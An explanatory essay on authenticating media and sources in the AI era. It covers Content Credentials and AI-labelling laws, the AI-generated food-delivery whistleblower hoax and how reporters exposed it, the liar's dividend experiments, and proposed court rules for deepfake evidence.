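Content Credentials have wide but patchy support. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates back the standard. Google's Pixel 10 phone and some professional cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon support it. Apple's own system works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro models, and only when the user turns it on. At launch, people in the EU could view reference images but not take them, and the feature was unavailable in China.

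News organizations are still at an early stage of adopting Content Credentials. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, wrote in July that media organizations around the world were "exploring" them. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a report on a summit of broadcasters in Tokyo, the Japanese journalist 小寺 (2026) writes that Sony released the first camcorder to support the standard in 2025, and that more of the photos that reach broadcasters now have credentials. But he adds that specialist news-editing software mostly doesn't support them, and that a broadcaster has to preserve them all the way to the viewer's television. He also observes that the task now is to sign what is real, although people once hoped the standard would expose fakes.

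The British government began testing credentials on some of its own digital content in October, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. This is probably the easiest kind of case, because a government wants to be known as the source, can manage its own signing keys, and mainly needs to expose impostors. A private person with a complaint may not want to be identified.

Laws focus on marking what AI produces. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers of generative AI must mark their output so that software can recognize it, and organizations that use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* says these duties apply from August 2, 2026. EU legislators had agreed on a proposal to give systems already on the market until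 December 2 to add their marks. On August 2, BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported that the duties had taken effect.

In June, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show that they comply. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) summarizes its commitments. AI providers promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can and to offer a detection tool whose results ordinary people can understand. Organizations that publish deepfakes promise to label them visibly. CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

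California goes further by also covering genuine media. According to Young and colleagues, its AI Transparency Act requires large online platforms to show available provenance data from January 2027. From 2028, makers of new phones and cameras sold in the state must let users add such data to what they record. The researchers worry that platforms may end up displaying traditional, unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. The law also requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible, which the researchers consider technically infeasible.

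These laws should make it easier to recognize AI output from people who aren't trying to hide it, but they will help less with a false dismissal letter. The EU's duty to disclose deepfakes is aimed at professional use, and a private forger can choose software that adds no marks. Marking is especially weak for text. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its Claude models, but Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing can defeat any text watermark and that detection works poorly on short passages. A mark also shows only that AI was involved, not that a letter is false.

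### When provenance data exposes a source

WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people use video to document abuses, has reasons to both want and fear provenance systems. Gregory, who works there, recalls that the group and its partners began building secure camera tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as false. A photo signed at capture would have been harder to dismiss. Young and colleagues call a signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against claims that real media are fake.

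The same record can identify the person who took the picture. Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, quotes a hypothetical case from a WITNESS report on C2PA and privacy. A documentary filmmaker installs editing software and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to stop this is in an advanced menu she has never opened. Months later she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organize. She sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but her name is attached to the file.

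Removing the name may not be enough to protect a photographer. WITNESS warns that someone could map their movements by combining locations, times and device identifiers from many published files, even if no single file reveals much. Checking a file can also leave a record of who looked at it. Governments could require people to attach their identity before publishing, without any change to the standard. Masnick thinks such demands are close to inevitable once provenance becomes mandatory. That seems too strong, since a rule about marking AI output doesn't need to identify anyone. But a law that covers cameras makes an identity requirement easier to add.

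WITNESS generally supports the transparency rules but wants better safeguards, which is a reasonable position. The case for the rules is strongest for AI companies, which can mark a generated picture without naming the customer. The strongest objection concerns genuine recordings by people in danger. Designers can reduce that danger by proving that a real camera took a picture without revealing whose camera it was. Apple tries to do this by putting the same signature on every reference image, so outsiders can't tell whether two came from one phone. Gregory praises this separation of trust from identity, but developers quoted by InfoQ object that the anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

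A frightened source can also give the original file to one person she trusts, such as a reporter, who can check the credentials in private and publish a copy without them. This keeps the source's name out of the public file, but readers can't check the signature and have to rely on the reporter.

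## How do journalists check a source and their documents?

A reporter who receives a leak often knows almost nothing about the person who sent it. She has to find out whether the sender is who they claim to be, whether the documents are authentic, and whether the story is true. In January 2026, someone used AI tools to deceive several reporters on all three points.

### The food-delivery whistleblower

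On January 2 a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a confession about an unnamed food-delivery app. The writer claimed to be a software engineer about to leave the company. He alleged that the app slowed standard orders to make priority delivery look faster and gave each driver a "desperation score". If a driver accepted every bad order late at night, the software supposedly stopped showing him well-paid ones.

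The post received 86,000 upvotes and reached Reddit's front page, and a screenshot of it on X drew more than 36 million views. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, technology reporter Casey Newton describes messaging the post's writer, who answered nine minutes later on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The writer said other news organizations had wanted more personal information than he was willing to risk sharing. He offered a photo of his employee badge with the name blurred, then sent what looked like an Uber Eats badge.

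Newton asked for more evidence. The next morning he received an 18-page report, dated October 2024 and marked "Confidential" on every page, which appeared to come from a "Marketplace Dynamics Group" at Uber. It was full of charts and formulas, and it fooled him at first because he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. It included proposals near the end to find distressed drivers through their Apple Watches and to listen for crying through their phones. The source mentioned other reporters had the report too, and asked when Newton would publish.

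Newton asked whether any current or former coworkers could help him understand it. "Not really," the man replied. Newton was now suspicious, so he uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect the invisible watermark in images that Google's generators produce. According to Gemini, Google AI had edited or generated most or all of the picture. Newton then told the man he would need his name and a LinkedIn profile. The man wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted his Signal account a few hours later.

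A former engineer at a ridesharing company read the report for Newton and found mistakes. He said that such companies run experiments and describe the results in narrow documents, and that they don't write down plans to exploit people and evade regulators. Reddit users had noticed that the post was written in much better English than its author's replies to comments. Uber Eats and DoorDash denied that the post was about them.

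The hoaxer exchanged Signal messages with Alex Schultz of the publication Hard Reset as well as with Newton. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes Schultz, who concluded that the hoaxer was trying to get a reporter to publish a libelous scoop. The Verge, a technology news site, had shared the thread and asked readers which company they thought it was about. It left the question up, uncorrected, after reporting that the post was probably AI-generated.

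### Why eighteen pages used to count for something

Newton writes that for most of his career the report would have seemed highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to put together. A real employee only had to copy an existing file, while a prankster would have needed weeks to invent one and had little to gain. The report's length was therefore evidence that it was real, as the detail was in the tenant's account of her landlord's threats. Newton estimates that an AI system can now produce such a report within minutes and a badge within seconds. In an article for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), verification expert Henk van Ess recounts making an entire fake political scandal in 28 minutes for eight dollars.

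A bored individual can now fabricate an eighteen-page document, but length never offered much protection against forgers with money and a strong motive, such as intelligence services. Two days before the final vote in France's 2017 presidential election, Russian military intelligence leaked emails related to Emmanuel Macron's campaign. Some were authentic, which made the fake ones more believable.

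Newton argues that no good reporter would have published a story based on one document from an unknown source, but that plenty would have spent time investigating it. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter about digital deception, told him that the lost time is harmful because reporters could have spent it on real leads. Some Russian influence operations send newsrooms bogus leads to waste reporters' time.

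A long document can still help a reporter, but only if an expert reads it. Eighteen pages gave the engineer far more to find fault with than a one-page memo would have, and a forger who doesn't understand the business well will make more mistakes the more he writes.

### Which checks would work again

The watermark exposed the badge because the hoaxer happened to use a Google tool and left the mark in place. If the hoaxer had used a generator that adds no watermark, or one whose watermark Gemini can't read, Newton would have had no warning. In July 2026, detection tools caught a fake photo of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support in the same way, according to Tech Policy Press. These successes are probably a poor guide to how often the check works, because forgeries that pass it go unreported.

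A genuine source could also fail this check, for instance if he blurred his name with an AI photo editor. Before accusing anyone, the reporter should ask what the source did to the picture and request the original.

Asking for a name worked because the hoaxer had not prepared one. A more patient forger could have built a LinkedIn profile beforehand, with a work history and an AI-generated portrait, and could have asked a language model to make the report narrower and duller. That would have removed most of what struck the engineer as odd. The engineer's rule also has exceptions. Uber had a secret tool, called Greyball, for evading law enforcement, and a reporter who assumed that companies never put such things in writing might dismiss a genuine leak.

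The contrast between polished post and misspelled replies suggested only that the writer had used AI for the post, not that he was lying.

Newton's question about coworkers is harder to defeat, but only if the reporter finds the coworkers herself. The post, the badge and the report all came from one person, so their agreement was very weak evidence. It was also suspicious, because the report was supposedly about the design of an AI system, yet it supported every accusation in the post, including those that had nothing to do with the score. A former Uber employee whom the reporter chose from public records could have told her whether a Marketplace Dynamics Group ever existed. The forger could defeat that check only with real inside knowledge or an accomplice whom the reporter happened to choose.

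A company's denial helps much less, because a guilty company would probably deny the story too. Past misconduct is also ambiguous evidence. DoorDash once took drivers' tips, which makes a new accusation against a delivery app more plausible, but also makes such an app a better subject for a hoax. The blogger at Pixel Envy argued that people should have been more skeptical for this reason, and that believing such posts undermines the well-documented evidence of real abuses.

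### Tools as part of the work

In June 2026, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and New York University's journalism institute brought reporters, researchers and technologists together to discuss these problems. The resulting report, *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), separates *authentication*, which confirms that an item is what someone claims it is, from *verification*, which establishes whether it supports the facts in the story. In one of its examples, a signed file from the camera could show that a photo of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel was real, but reporters at The New York Times still had to ask weapons experts whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile.

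Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) advises newsrooms not to treat any software tool's result as definitive proof that something is real or fake. It recommends using different tools at different stages, so that their combined results give more confidence. The guide lists tools for images, audio, video and documents, but CITP has not tested all of them.

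The head of ZeroGPT, which makes a detector, gave good reasons for this caution to NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites. He said that resizing or compressing a real image can cause a false alarm, and so can blur, high contrast and unusual lighting, which are common in news pictures from conflict zones. Human expertise also dates quickly. A journalist on the Canadian broadcaster CBC's verification team says in Review of Journalism's *Newsroom Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* that signs of fakery his team relied on a year earlier no longer work.

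Reporters at the workshop complained that they can't use a result such as "70% confidence that this image is not AI-generated". They want to know whether the picture is authentic, and often can't explain to readers where the 70% came from. The complaint is understandable, but a tool that answered only yes or no, without showing its uncertainty, would be worse, and would encourage the habit that the guide warns against. An editor has to decide whether to publish, but she can base that decision on several pieces of evidence without treating any one of them as certain.

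A reporter checking footage should first save the original, since the person who posted it may delete it. Malachy Browne, who helped found The New York Times' visual investigations team, told GIJN that reporters should next ask who took the video, where, when and why, what is happening in it, and how they know. Detection software can help with several of these questions, but it can't answer the last one. For a leaked document, the reporter should ask who created it, who had access to it and how the source obtained it, and only then whether its contents match other people's accounts and other records.

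### Several cameras, a crater and a witness

Visual investigators have the most experience checking material from strangers. They became prominent around 2011, when the Arab Spring and then the Syrian civil war produced a lot of phone footage from places too dangerous for reporters. Their basic skill is geolocation, working out where a video was filmed by matching its buildings and terrain to maps and satellite images. Shadows can help them estimate the time of day.

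Footage from several independent cameras is much stronger evidence than a single clip. In January 2026, an officer of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good, and federal officials said that she had run him over. Video journalists at the Star Tribune, a Minnesota newspaper, lined up bystanders' clips on an editing timeline. Each gunshot left a visible spike in the audio, so the team could match the same instant from different angles, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2026). Their frame-by-frame analysis contradicted the official account. The New York Times also examined the footage and found no sign that the officer had been run over.

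A forger can fake one clip in minutes, but faking several angles is harder because the clips must match each other in every movement and sound, and must also match footage shot by strangers. Such recordings have mattered in court. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) cites a ProPublica investigation of more than 300 arrests of protesters and bystanders during the immigration sweeps of early 2026. More than a third of the cases collapsed after video contradicted the arresting officers' statements.

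Genuine footage can still mislead the people who analyze it. In October 2023 an explosion struck the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital complex in Gaza City, and bystanders filmed the flames, the charred cars and the cratered parking lot. The videos did not show who was responsible. Several newsrooms and independent groups then published analyses that contradicted each other, and some had to issue corrections, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we can't trust our eyes*. AI played no part in these errors. In *When seeing is no longer believing*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports Browne's view that skilful graphics and video editing aren't enough because "you need to have the reporting right as well".

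That reporting includes evidence from outside the video. Weapons experts can examine a crater or a missile fragment, and reporters can ask witnesses what happened before the camera started. GIJN's *Using Satellite Imagery to Investigate War Crimes* describes how Manisha Ganguly of the Guardian combined satellite images with videos, medical records and witness testimony for an investigation in Gaza. A forger would have to falsify each of these separately.

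Satellite images are useful partly because several companies photograph the same ground. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that was hidden on Yandex Maps under repeated squares of fake trees but visible in images from other providers. This check works only if other providers keep publishing, and in April 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East. Alison Killing of the Financial Times told the Review that far less public footage has come out of Iran and Gaza than came out of Syria and Ukraine, so investigators have fewer clips to compare.

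A matching location is also weaker evidence than it used to be, because video generators can now imitate real places. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* discusses a video of a strike in Tajrish, in Tehran, that experts could not agree on. Van Ess warns about "hybrid" images, in which everything is authentic except one detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform, so the street, weather and shadows would all pass inspection. He thinks a newsroom that relies only on detectors or only on old-fashioned detective work will probably fail.

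Doing both is expensive. Ganguly says such investigations once took little more than a laptop, a phone and perhaps a camera, but may now require costly software. Free tools still allow a small newsroom to start, but Schellmann and colleagues observe that mostly the largest and best-funded organizations can afford specialist staff. They suggest that newsrooms share the work of verification, much as wire services once pooled reporting. Newsrooms would then not each have to check the same hoax, though a mistake by the shared team would reach all of them.

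### Telling readers what remains uncertain

Most checking happens before publication, so readers can't see it. Schellmann and colleagues recommend that newsrooms explain their methods in the article itself, for instance in a "How We Reported This" box, and link to the original documents where possible. Because online creators have no well-known employer to vouch for them, they already explain their expertise, answer questions and argue with critics in public.

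An explanation is most useful if it separates what the newsroom confirmed from what it did not. If Newton's source had been genuine, Newton might have written that he had confirmed the man's job at Uber and that two former colleagues recognized the scoring system, but that nobody had established whether the company ever used it. Readers would learn much less from a general note that the newsroom "could not independently verify" the document. The Star Tribune team went further and held back material it could not confirm.

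Signed files won't remove the need for such explanations soon. One news organization told the workshop that it had tried to preserve Content Credentials on its photos. Its first piece of software stripped this signed data until the supplier fixed it, and its publishing system still removes the data before readers see the picture, so readers have to take the organization's word that it checked. Schellmann and colleagues suspect that a new badge of authenticity could help a local newspaper but weaken a famous one by implying that its name is no longer enough.

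### Reporters and sources who don't exist

Readers and editors now have to check journalists too. In the fall of 2026 the news site Futurism investigated a company run by three Australian brothers that had bought dozens of legitimate news publications. The company published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names, many with invented credentials, according to GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists*. Some stories contained contradictions typical of unedited AI text. After Futurism asked for comment, the company deleted dozens of profiles and articles and later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". It then kept publishing AI-generated stories under the names of real people or a generic "editorial team".

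The case shows why a publication's age and name are weak guarantees of reliability once someone can buy them. It also matters for Newton's request for a LinkedIn profile, because an invented engineer could cite an invented reporter's articles about him, and a hurried fact-checker might count the two as independent sources.

Newsrooms face a similar problem with the people they quote as examples, such as a tenant in a story about evictions or a patient in one about waiting lists. Editors have often checked these people lightly because the story doesn't depend on any one of them, so a freelancer who needs a quote or a company that wants publicity can easily invent one. An editor can get the tenant's contact details from the freelancer, call the tenant, and then ask to see a court notice or speak to a neighbor. The call alone may not prove that the tenant is real. Workshop participants noted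 that journalists often have no reliable way to tell whether the person on a phone or Zoom call is human, and the report calls for technologists to develop "humanness checks", though these wouldn't catch an actor posing as the tenant.

### Asking an anonymous source for a name

Newton's hoaxer justified secrecy with the best reason a real whistleblower has. An employee who leaks documents may lose her job or be sued, and she can't know how careful a reporter will be. Refusing to give a name is therefore common among both honest and dishonest sources.

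Suppose that 100 strangers offer a newsroom leaks from their employers and that only 10 are genuine. The newsroom asks each to prove who they are in confidence. Six of the genuine sources agree, and five hoaxers pass with false identities. More than half of the remaining 11 are genuine, up from a tenth of the original group, and the reporters have time to investigate them all. But the newsroom has lost the other four genuine sources. They are among the 89 people who refused, and checking all 89 would take far more time than most newsrooms have.

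The newsroom can reduce that loss by making it less dangerous for sources to identify themselves. Newton needed the man's name only for himself and promised to do his best to keep him anonymous in print. A source who still hesitates could meet one reporter in person and show an identity card and a payslip without letting anyone copy them, or use a digital credential that reveals only part of a record. Schellmann and colleagues find that existing tools are better at checking content than at checking who is presenting it, and call for better ways to check identity without exposing people.

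Checking the documents can also expose the source. If the reporter sends the file to the company for comment, the company may look up who opened it, or may have given each employee a slightly different copy and recognize whose it is. Describing the contents is safer than sending the file. Signed camera data carries a similar risk, so some news organizations give photographers in hostile places equipment that doesn't record it. They then have to publish those pictures without the credentials that accompany their others.

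Sometimes a reporter can pursue a story without learning who sent the tip. If the claim about a desperation score were true, for example, drivers who accepted every order should see worse offers. A newsroom could test this by asking a few dozen drivers to accept every order for two weeks and a similar group to be choosy, then comparing the pay that the app offered them. If the first group's offers got worse, the newsroom would have its own evidence.

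## What happens when true evidence is dismissed as fake?

A delivery company that really did score its drivers' desperation could now dismiss a genuine leak as another AI fake by pointing to the January hoax. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a wrongdoer can benefit by calling true evidence fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the *liar's dividend* in a 2019 article on deepfakes.

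Politicians dismissed real evidence as fake before AI made such claims plausible. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) recount how Spain's foreign minister responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 by talking of "fake photos". Diamantis and colleagues note that in 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that photos of the crowds at a Kamala Harris rally were fake. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped provoke a failed military coup.

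### Do denials work?

Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of an offensive or embarrassing remark that one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had really made. Most read a report, but in two experiments some watched a video. Some participants then saw no reply from the politician, while others saw one, written by the researchers, that dismissed the report as false. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true amid so much misinformation, and another blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

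Politicians who dismissed written reports as misinformation had more support than those who stayed silent. Across four experiments, stressing uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of participants opposed a politician who stayed silent, but only 32–34% opposed one who called the report misinformation. Even voters from the other party softened, though on average only from strong to milder opposition.

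Silence is a weak comparison, however. In the one experiment that tested other replies, claiming misinformation gained 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Claiming misinformation may therefore work little better than simply lying. Schiff and colleagues also suggest that plain denials may have become more believable because people know how much is fake, but they cannot test this with their data.

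Denials mostly failed against video. In February 2021, neither blaming opponents nor stressing uncertainty helped a politician whose remark participants had watched. In November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but stressing uncertainty still had no effect. Schiff and colleagues think people trust video more because it resembles seeing an event for themselves and seems harder to fake. The wording may also have mattered, since a politician denying a written report said only that it was false, while one denying a video had to allege that it was a deepfake. The later result came just after an election, when party loyalty was strong, and by then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22%.

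In one experiment, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim of misinformation removed the gain in support. Williamson, in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, takes this as a sign that fact-checking remains a viable strategy. But the gain was only 0.08 standard deviations and barely statistically significant, so the fact-check had only a small effect to remove.

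*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a newer experiment that found a liar's dividend for video. In early 2024, 182 people in Germany, most of them students, watched a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. They imagined that they had come across it on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk, then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 after the lie, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

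Much of that gap may come from the apology, which admits to being drunk at work. Grohmann and colleagues had no comparison group in which the politician stayed silent. They also estimated that the lie raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points, of which only 0.20 came from making people think the clip was fake. Still, the lie made people doubt a real video. For one of the politicians, participants were on average undecided about whether the clip was manipulated, even after reading his apology.

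Both datasets predate the video generators of 2025 and 2026. If people resisted denials because they thought video was hard to fake, denials have probably become more effective since. Genuine footage of poor quality may be especially easy to deny. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, found that distortions in a video can make it less credible, and people who film an emergency on a cheap phone can't avoid such distortions.

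Teaching people about fakes need not make them distrust everything. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five kinds of short training on 1,200 Americans in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. The training improved people's ability to tell real images from deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points, and they trusted real images as much as before. A general warning that anything can be fake doesn't teach people to tell the difference.

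### A living commander and a row of graves

In April 2023, war broke out in Sudan between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. In the first weeks, supporters of the army spread the claim that Hemedti was dead. When footage of him appeared, they said it was AI-generated or showed a double, a twin or even a humanoid robot. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) reports that prominent politicians repeated the claim, though deepfake detection contradicted it.

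Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organization, later surveyed people about the rumor. A video of a man talking would once have settled whether he was alive, but of the 378 respondents who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing that he was dead, only 52.6% believed it was real. The other 47.4% either distrusted it or were unsure, and the figures don't separate those two groups.

A denial by a single politician did much worse. In mid-2023 someone leaked a recording of Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, discussing the 2018 revolution and its leaders in embarrassing terms. Ardol said his rivals had made it with AI. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement and found that 91.4% distrusted it and 1.9% accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet produce overlapping voices, local slang and inside jokes. Others said Ardol was too unimportant for anyone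 to fake.

The most-liked comments are not a fair sample of Sudanese opinion, but Mohamed's explanation of the contrast is plausible. Many people wanted Hemedti dead, as punishment or in the hope of ending the war, whereas few had reason to want Ardol's recording to be fake. So people can dismiss true evidence because doing so suits them, whether or not a liar prompts them. The commenters' technical argument against Ardol would be much weaker today because voice software has improved.

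On February 28, 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 people killed, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot, 2026) reports that the photograph was later verified as authentic.

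The accounts had some reason to be suspicious, since the Iranian state has a long record of lying and of calling evidence of its own violence foreign fabrication. A listener who follows Hume would put little trust in such a source. But a poor record is only a reason to check the photograph, and it doesn't justify announcing that it is fake. The families had not told those earlier lies, yet they had to prove that their children were dead.

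Disbelief can also put people in danger. Rigot writes that during the June 2025 attacks, many Iranians assumed their government was inventing or exaggerating the deaths until they saw the consequences themselves. They had also learned to distrust Israel's warnings about strikes, and fake emergency alerts circulated alongside official ones. Someone who dismissed a genuine warning might have stayed in a building that was about to be hit.

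### Whose word suffers most

In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker used the term *testimonial injustice* for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credence than the speaker deserves. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom an all-white jury in Alabama disbelieves despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth. A hearer who disbelieves a true story because of an innocent mistake does not commit testimonial injustice, because the injustice lies in the prejudice.

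A general rise in suspicion can make existing prejudice more harmful, even if it affects everyone equally. Suppose a caseworker helps anyone she thinks is at least 80% likely to be telling the truth. She puts one woman at 95% and another, with the same story and evidence, at 85% because she is prejudiced against the second woman's accent. Both get help. If news of AI-fabricated stories then halves the odds she gives each woman of telling the truth, the first falls to about 90% and still gets help, but the second falls to about 74% and doesn't.

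People with little other evidence also lose more when a true record is dismissed. Abuse survivors are an example, because most abuse happens where nobody is filming. A survivor may have nothing but her word and a few voicemails, and the man who left them can now say that she cloned his voice. That claim is easy to make, but to rebut it she may need the original phone, the phone company's records and an expert, and she may have left the phone behind when she fled.

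Refugees often have the same difficulty with documents. An asylum officer can't easily confirm an arrest with the police force that made it, and asking might endanger relatives who stayed behind. The applicant may also need to submit her statement in a language she barely speaks. The officer may mistake her language errors for contradictions if she writes it alone, or suspect that a machine invented the story if she uses a chatbot to translate it into fluent prose. AI detectors have made similar mistakes about honest writers who polished their English, and suspicious readers can make them too.

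Sometimes people doubt that the speaker exists at all. Rigot describes Saeed Ismail, who was displaced from northern Gaza at 22 and went online to raise money to feed his family. Users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. Garbled lettering was a common flaw in AI images, but misspelled English is also common on mass-produced textiles in places where people use it as decoration. Ismail spent hours arguing that he was real.

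His accusers may not have known what blankets in Gaza look like. If that was the reason, rather than prejudice, Fricker would probably call their accusation a mistake and not an injustice. But such mistakes are unlikely to affect everyone equally. Readers find fault most easily with surroundings they don't know, so people who live far from their audience will face more false accusations than people who live nearby.

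### Who has to prove what

A US federal court normally lets the jury decide whether a recording is genuine. The side offering it need only produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what that side claims. Testimony from a witness with knowledge of the recording is usually enough. The other side can then try to persuade the jury that it is fake.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which develops changes to the federal rules, has drafted Rule 901(c), an exception for deepfakes. Under the draft, someone who says that AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree, so a bare claim would not be enough. The side offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic.

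Courts already discourage lawyers from raising general doubts about whether evidence is real. In a 2019 case, a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message, because he had not connected the demonstration to the messages in his case. In 2021, a federal court in New York reversed a judgment for a defendant whose lawyer had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without basis.

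The committee has not proposed Rule 901(c) for adoption because few courts have had to deal with deepfakes, but it wants to keep the text ready in case they need it. The committee considered a survey of nearly 1,000 judges (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*), and only fifteen respondents reported having dealt with the issue.

That figure leaves out fakes that nobody questioned. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings convincing enough to get someone indicted. Prosecutors later dropped the charges without explanation, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the recordings. The rule-makers learned of the case because one judge mentioned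 it in the survey.

The committee has also held back a separate proposal, Rule 707, which would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to AI output that a party openly offers as evidence, such as a program's comparison of two artworks. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* mentions a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta warned that month that deepfakes could challenge US courts. Even so, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario is moving faster. Wilbur's *Ontario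 to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that a committee there has drafted civil rules that cover deepfakes and expected to have the text in November.

A further proposal deals with the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, often on the basis of phone videos. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, uses the term *synthetic doubt* for an objection that a digital item may be AI-generated or AI-altered. He proposes that the court handle such objections in three stages:

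1. The side offering a video explains where it came from and how investigators collected and stored it. The more important the video is to the case, the more detail they owe.
2. The side objecting gives a concrete reason to doubt this particular video, such as a missing original, inconsistent metadata or a documented alert from a detector. It isn't enough to say that videos can be deepfaked, or that this one has no Content Credentials.
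3. The judges choose a proportionate response. They may order the other side to hand over files, hear an expert, give the video less weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

However, the court's founding treaty forbids placing any "onus of rebuttal" on the accused. Dashti answers that requiring defendants to give a reason for their objection doesn't require them to prove the evidence is fake. The court already requires defendants to give notice of an alibi without making them prove their innocence. He concedes that the comparison would fail if judges demanded an expert report before considering the objection. He also argues that judges should ask less of a defendant who hasn't seen the original file when the prosecution holds it, and should require less scrutiny for an arrest warrant than at trial. No ICC chamber has yet decided a fully developed objection of this kind.

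### Should a bare allegation be enough?

Suppose that parties offer a court 1,000 recordings, of which 980 are genuine and 20 are fake. If merely alleging that a recording is fake forces the other side to prove it genuine, opponents will object every time, because they lose nothing by objecting. Suppose also that one in ten people with a genuine recording can't prove it is genuine, because they have lost the original or can't afford an expert. The court would then exclude 98 genuine recordings to catch at most 20 fakes.

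Now suppose that objectors must first give a concrete reason, and that they can find one for 15 of the fakes and for 100 genuine recordings with innocent oddities. The court reviews 115 recordings instead of 1,000 and wrongly excludes only 10 genuine ones. Five fakes reach the jury. If objectors instead had to prove that a recording was fake, and could do so for only 6 of the 20 fakes, hardly any genuine recordings would be excluded, but 14 fakes would reach the jury.

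| What triggers exclusion | Recordings reviewed | Genuine recordings excluded | Fakes admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any allegation, unless the other side proves authenticity | 1,000 | 98 | 0 |
| A supported allegation, unless the other side proves authenticity | 115 | 10 | 5 |
| Proof of fakery by the objector | 115 | 0 | 14 |

Requiring some support seems clearly better than accepting a bare allegation, unless fakes are far more common or harmful than this. A jury may still reject the 5 fakes that get through, but nobody will hear the 98 genuine recordings that a judge excludes. This result depends on objectors being able to examine the evidence. If they never see the original files and can find reasons to doubt only 5 of the fakes, 15 get through. Dashti's rule about access therefore matters as much as the requirement to give a reason, and the US draft would be fairer with a similar rule.

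It is less clear how much support the US draft would require for a claim that evidence is fake. A man who swears that he never left a voicemail has arguably given a jury enough to find that it is fake, since juries may believe a single witness. If judges accepted his word as enough, anyone willing to lie under oath could trigger the inquiry, but if they required more, an innocent man who couldn't afford an expert might have no way to object.

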